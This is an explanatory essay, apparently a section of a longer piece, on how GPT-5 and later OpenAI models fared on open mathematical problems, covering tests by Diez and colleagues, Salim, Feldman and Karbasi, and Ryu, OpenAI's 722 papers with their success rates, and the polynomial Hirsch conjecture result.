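Even if the missing proof were available, its weighted sum would not show whether the model had discovered the proof or remembered it, because only one choice of weights reaches 1.75/L. The comparison of the proofs showed that such a sum cannot use the pair (1, 0), and the same reasoning excludes (1, 2). The sum must also work when the three gradients are nearly equal, which excludes (0, 2). The weights on the remaining three pairs must then be 3/2, 1/2 and 1/2, as in the second version. Only the training cutoff and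 a log of the run could distinguish discovery from recall.

### A question nobody had answered

Diez and colleagues tested GPT-5 on a question with no known answer. It came from their own speciality, the Malliavin–Stein method, which measures how far a random quantity is from the normal distribution, or bell curve. In their question, Z was a sum of two multiple Wiener–Itô integrals, one of odd order and one of even order. These integrals are standard building blocks for anything that depends on Gaussian noise. Earlier in 2025, other mathematicians had proved that if Z has variance 1 and the average of Z⁴ approaches 3, its value for the bell curve, then the distribution of Z approaches the bell curve. They had not shown how fast. Diez and colleagues asked GPT-5 for a rate that depends only on κ, the amount by which the average of Z⁴ exceeds 3.

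Under the resulting theorem, the probability of any event differs from its bell-curve value by at most √(6κ). If the average of Z⁴ is 3.0001, for instance, the difference is at most about 0.025.

GPT-5's first answer took three minutes. It had the right approach and a broadly correct theorem, but a wrong formula for the covariance of the squares of the two integrals, a measure of how much the squares vary together. The researchers asked the model to check the formula, and it returned the same formula with a wrong explanation. It found and corrected the mistake only after they pointed to the false identity behind it. The researchers said the error could have invalidated the whole proof.

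Their paper still contains a smaller mistake, which three specialists missed despite going through the argument carefully. The inequalities listed in the proof add up to 2κ, but the last step has 1.5κ, so they give √(8κ), not √(6κ). The theorem is still true because the odd-order and even-order parts of the error are uncorrelated, which gives a smaller constant than either.

They then asked GPT-5 for a version with Poisson noise, which describes random counts, and opened a new session in case the long conversation was hurting the model's performance. GPT-5 quickly identified that the Gaussian argument does not carry over because certain mixed averages no longer vanish. It missed that the covariance of the squares still cannot be negative, which follows from a paper they had told it to use. When they asked whether anything in that paper implied this, the model replied "short answer: no". When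 they pointed to equation (2.4), it immediately reached the right conclusion. It later produced a counterexample to show that the theorem needs its extra assumptions.

Diez and colleagues called the model an "executor" of their prompts and compared it to a junior assistant. It could combine known ideas but had not produced a new one. They expected such a tool to save time early in a project and found "quite the opposite", because they had to check everything. They also feared a flood of correct but minor papers, and doctoral students who never learn to struggle with a problem. Their test was harder than Bubeck's in that no published answer could leak into the prompts or the model, but easier in that experts stood by to correct each mistake.

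In *Accelerating mathematical research with language models*, Adil Salim describes a similar division of labour with GPT-5 Pro, on a lemma in convex analysis that he needed for his own research. He wanted to know how the gradient of a strictly convex function changes when the function is slightly perturbed and then replaced by the largest convex function below it. The model's first proofs wrongly assumed that good behaviour at one point extends to nearby points. After Salim objected, the model proposed that the perturbed function and its replacement are equal at that point when the perturbation is small enough, which turned out to be the key conjecture. It proved part of this with a technique he suggested but repeatedly used a false inequality in the rest, and he finished the proof himself.

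### Five conjectures and no help

In *Gödel Test*, Feldman and Karbasi (2025) tested GPT-5, without steering it, on five problems they wrote in their own field, submodular maximization. The field concerns values with diminishing returns. For example, a computer and a tablet are worth less together than the sum of their separate values because their uses overlap. Feldman and Karbasi meant the problems, which were new as far as they knew, to be easy enough that a strong student could solve all five within a day. They gave the model a short description of each problem and one or two related papers, but no hint of the expected answer.

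GPT-5 produced nearly correct solutions to three of the five problems. For one of these, it derived a different guarantee from the one the researchers had conjectured, and they then found that their conjecture was false. It failed on the fourth problem, which required combining results from two papers. On the fifth, it proposed the algorithm they had in mind but could not analyse it correctly. That problem proved harder than they had expected, and they no longer had a conjecture for it, so it may be fairer to exclude it and score GPT-5 three out of four.

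The first problem resembles Bubeck's. The task was to maximise the sum of two functions, one of which never decreases, while guaranteeing the largest possible fraction of what each contributes at the best point. After 2 minutes and 49 seconds, the model gave the fractions Feldman and Karbasi had conjectured, 1 − 1/e (about 63%) and 1/e (about 37%). It adapted the proof in the attached paper, staying close to it even where another approach was more natural. GPT-5 Pro had adapted Barzilai and Shamir's proof in the same way.

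So Bubeck's success was not a fluke. GPT-5 often solved problems with no published answer when it was given a paper and a question that one line of reasoning could settle. It failed when it had to combine ideas from different proofs. Feldman and Karbasi stress that five problems are too few to give a reliable success rate. They also warn that the false proofs looked convincing until examined in detail, so a user without their training could not have told the three good answers from the two bad ones.

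### A problem that had resisted experts

No one had previously tried and failed to answer any of these questions. In October, Ryu, who had said in August that a doctoral student could manage the step-size proof, supplied a test using a problem that he and several others had failed to solve years earlier. It concerned Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, which dates from 1983 and adds momentum to gradient descent. Mathematicians had long known that the method reduces the function value quickly, but not whether the points it visits always settle at a single minimum. Ryu picked the problem because he suspected that it had a simple solution that people had overlooked.

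OpenAI's *How GPT‑5 helped mathematician Ernest Ryu solve a 40-year-old open problem* (2025) describes about twelve hours of work over three days and nearly a dozen approaches. Ryu prompted GPT-5, judged each idea and dropped the unproductive ones. Many of the model's arguments were wrong, and he found that it checked its work better in a new conversation than in the one where it had made the mistake. The turning point was GPT-5's suggestion to restructure the method's equations. The suggestion was incorrect as written, but Ryu saw something useful in it, developed it rigorously and wrote the final proof himself. He credited GPT-5 with several key steps but did not list it as an author.

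Ryu estimated that without the model the proof might have taken weeks of concentrated work, and that he would have given up after three days. This is better evidence that the model can speed up research than Bubeck's experiment, where any time saved was hypothetical. It is weaker evidence that the model can prove theorems by itself, because Ryu had to find the usable idea among many bad ones, while Bubeck received a complete proof from one request. The account is also OpenAI's own publicity, although its description of the model's errors is unflattering.

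The researchers' different starting points can explain why their experiences of time differed. Diez and colleagues already knew how to approach their question, so checking the model's work could take as long as doing it themselves. Ryu lacked an approach, so a dozen quick suggestions were useful even if eleven failed.

### A success rate

By the summer of 2026 OpenAI was reporting much harder results, but at first it did not report its failures. In August it published solutions to ten problems with no progress on their main question for at least a decade, and said each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, raised the same objection as Hacker News had earlier, that the failures were missing. He noted that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution.

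OpenAI gave such a figure on 6 October, when it released 722 papers by an internal model. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI put the number of problems it had posed at roughly 4,000 and arranged the model's results in 372 groups. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) breaks the 372 groups down further. The last column below divides its counts by 4,000.

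| | Approximate number | Share of the 372 | Share of the problems posed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All groups of results | 372 | 100% | 9% |
| Problem fully solved | 234 | 63% | 6% |
| Only special cases solved | 100 | 27% | 2.5% |
| Complete proof in Lean | 156 | 42% | 4% |

By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in research mathematics.

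The rate of 6% or 9% is lower than the three out of five that GPT-5 managed for Feldman and Karbasi, but OpenAI posed major open problems, while Feldman and Karbasi wrote exercises meant to take a student an afternoon. The rate depends on the choice of problems as much as on the model. Leech and colleagues put the rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement at 45%. OpenAI also chose the problems in October, so the figure does not predict how the model would do on whatever a mathematician is working on.

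These runs were similar in format to Bubeck's experiment. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, about ten times what GPT-5 Pro used on the step-size problem. OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results, so readers can examine how the model worked in very few cases.

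The proofs in Lean address a different weakness, which is the difficulty of checking so many results. Bubeck could check half a page himself, but no expert can referee 722 papers in a week. Lean checks every step of a proof, so it would reject a plausible but false argument of the kind that Feldman and Karbasi had to analyze by hand. A human reader then only has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, quotes OpenAI's warning that some results without a Lean version "could have issues".

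None of this shows how often GPT-5 Pro would have succeeded in August 2025. The October model came more than a year later, and OpenAI has not reported testing GPT-5 Pro on the same 4,000 problems.

### Two old problems in optimization

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released results on the two most prominent open problems in linear programming, the part of convex optimization in which the function being optimized and all the constraints are linear. The constraints enclose a polyhedron, whose faces are called facets, and an optimal solution lies at one of its corners. The simplex method, a standard algorithm, moves along the edges from corner to corner until it reaches an optimal solution.

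How long that walk must be depends on the polyhedron's diameter, the largest number of edges needed to connect any two corners. Warren Hirsch proposed in 1957 that a polyhedron with n facets in d dimensions has a diameter of at most n − d. Francisco Santos disproved this in 2010 with a polyhedron that exceeds the limit by 5%. His result left open the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which says that some fixed polynomial in n and d bounds the diameter. Huiberts recalls in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that researchers were divided and most would not have bet either way.

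OpenAI's model disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture by constructing polyhedra whose diameters outgrow every polynomial. Kalai had made the conjecture the subject of Polymath3, an open online collaboration of mathematicians, in 2010, but the group could not settle it (Kalai, 2026, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*). On the same day, OpenAI released a proof of Erdős and Rado's sunflower conjecture, which concerns families of sets. Kalai had run a similar project on that conjecture, and had since put both problems on a public list of projects for people working with AI. Mathematicians had chosen these problems and publicly failed to solve them long before any model tried, which was not true of the step-size question.

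The other result is a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Leonid Khachiyan showed that the ellipsoid method solves linear programs in polynomial time, but the number of arithmetic operations it needs grows with the number of digits in the data. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of operations depends only on the number of variables and constraints. Whether such an algorithm exists is part of the ninth problem on Stephen Smale's list of great unsolved problems in mathematics.

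Huiberts, who works on the theory of the simplex method, accepted the Hirsch result without looking at the proof because it came with a Lean certificate. She expects the result to have little practical effect. The smallest polyhedron in the construction has a dimension of about 10 to the power 10¹⁹, and real implementations of the simplex method do not simply follow edges from one exact corner to the next. For example, they often shift the constraints slightly, and she and her colleagues had already proved that a simplex method with such shifts runs in polynomial time.

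Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that, as of 30 November, OpenAI had not disclosed what it asked the model about the Hirsch conjecture, how much computation the proof took or how much its researchers guided the work. Bubeck's far smaller experiment is better documented on these points.
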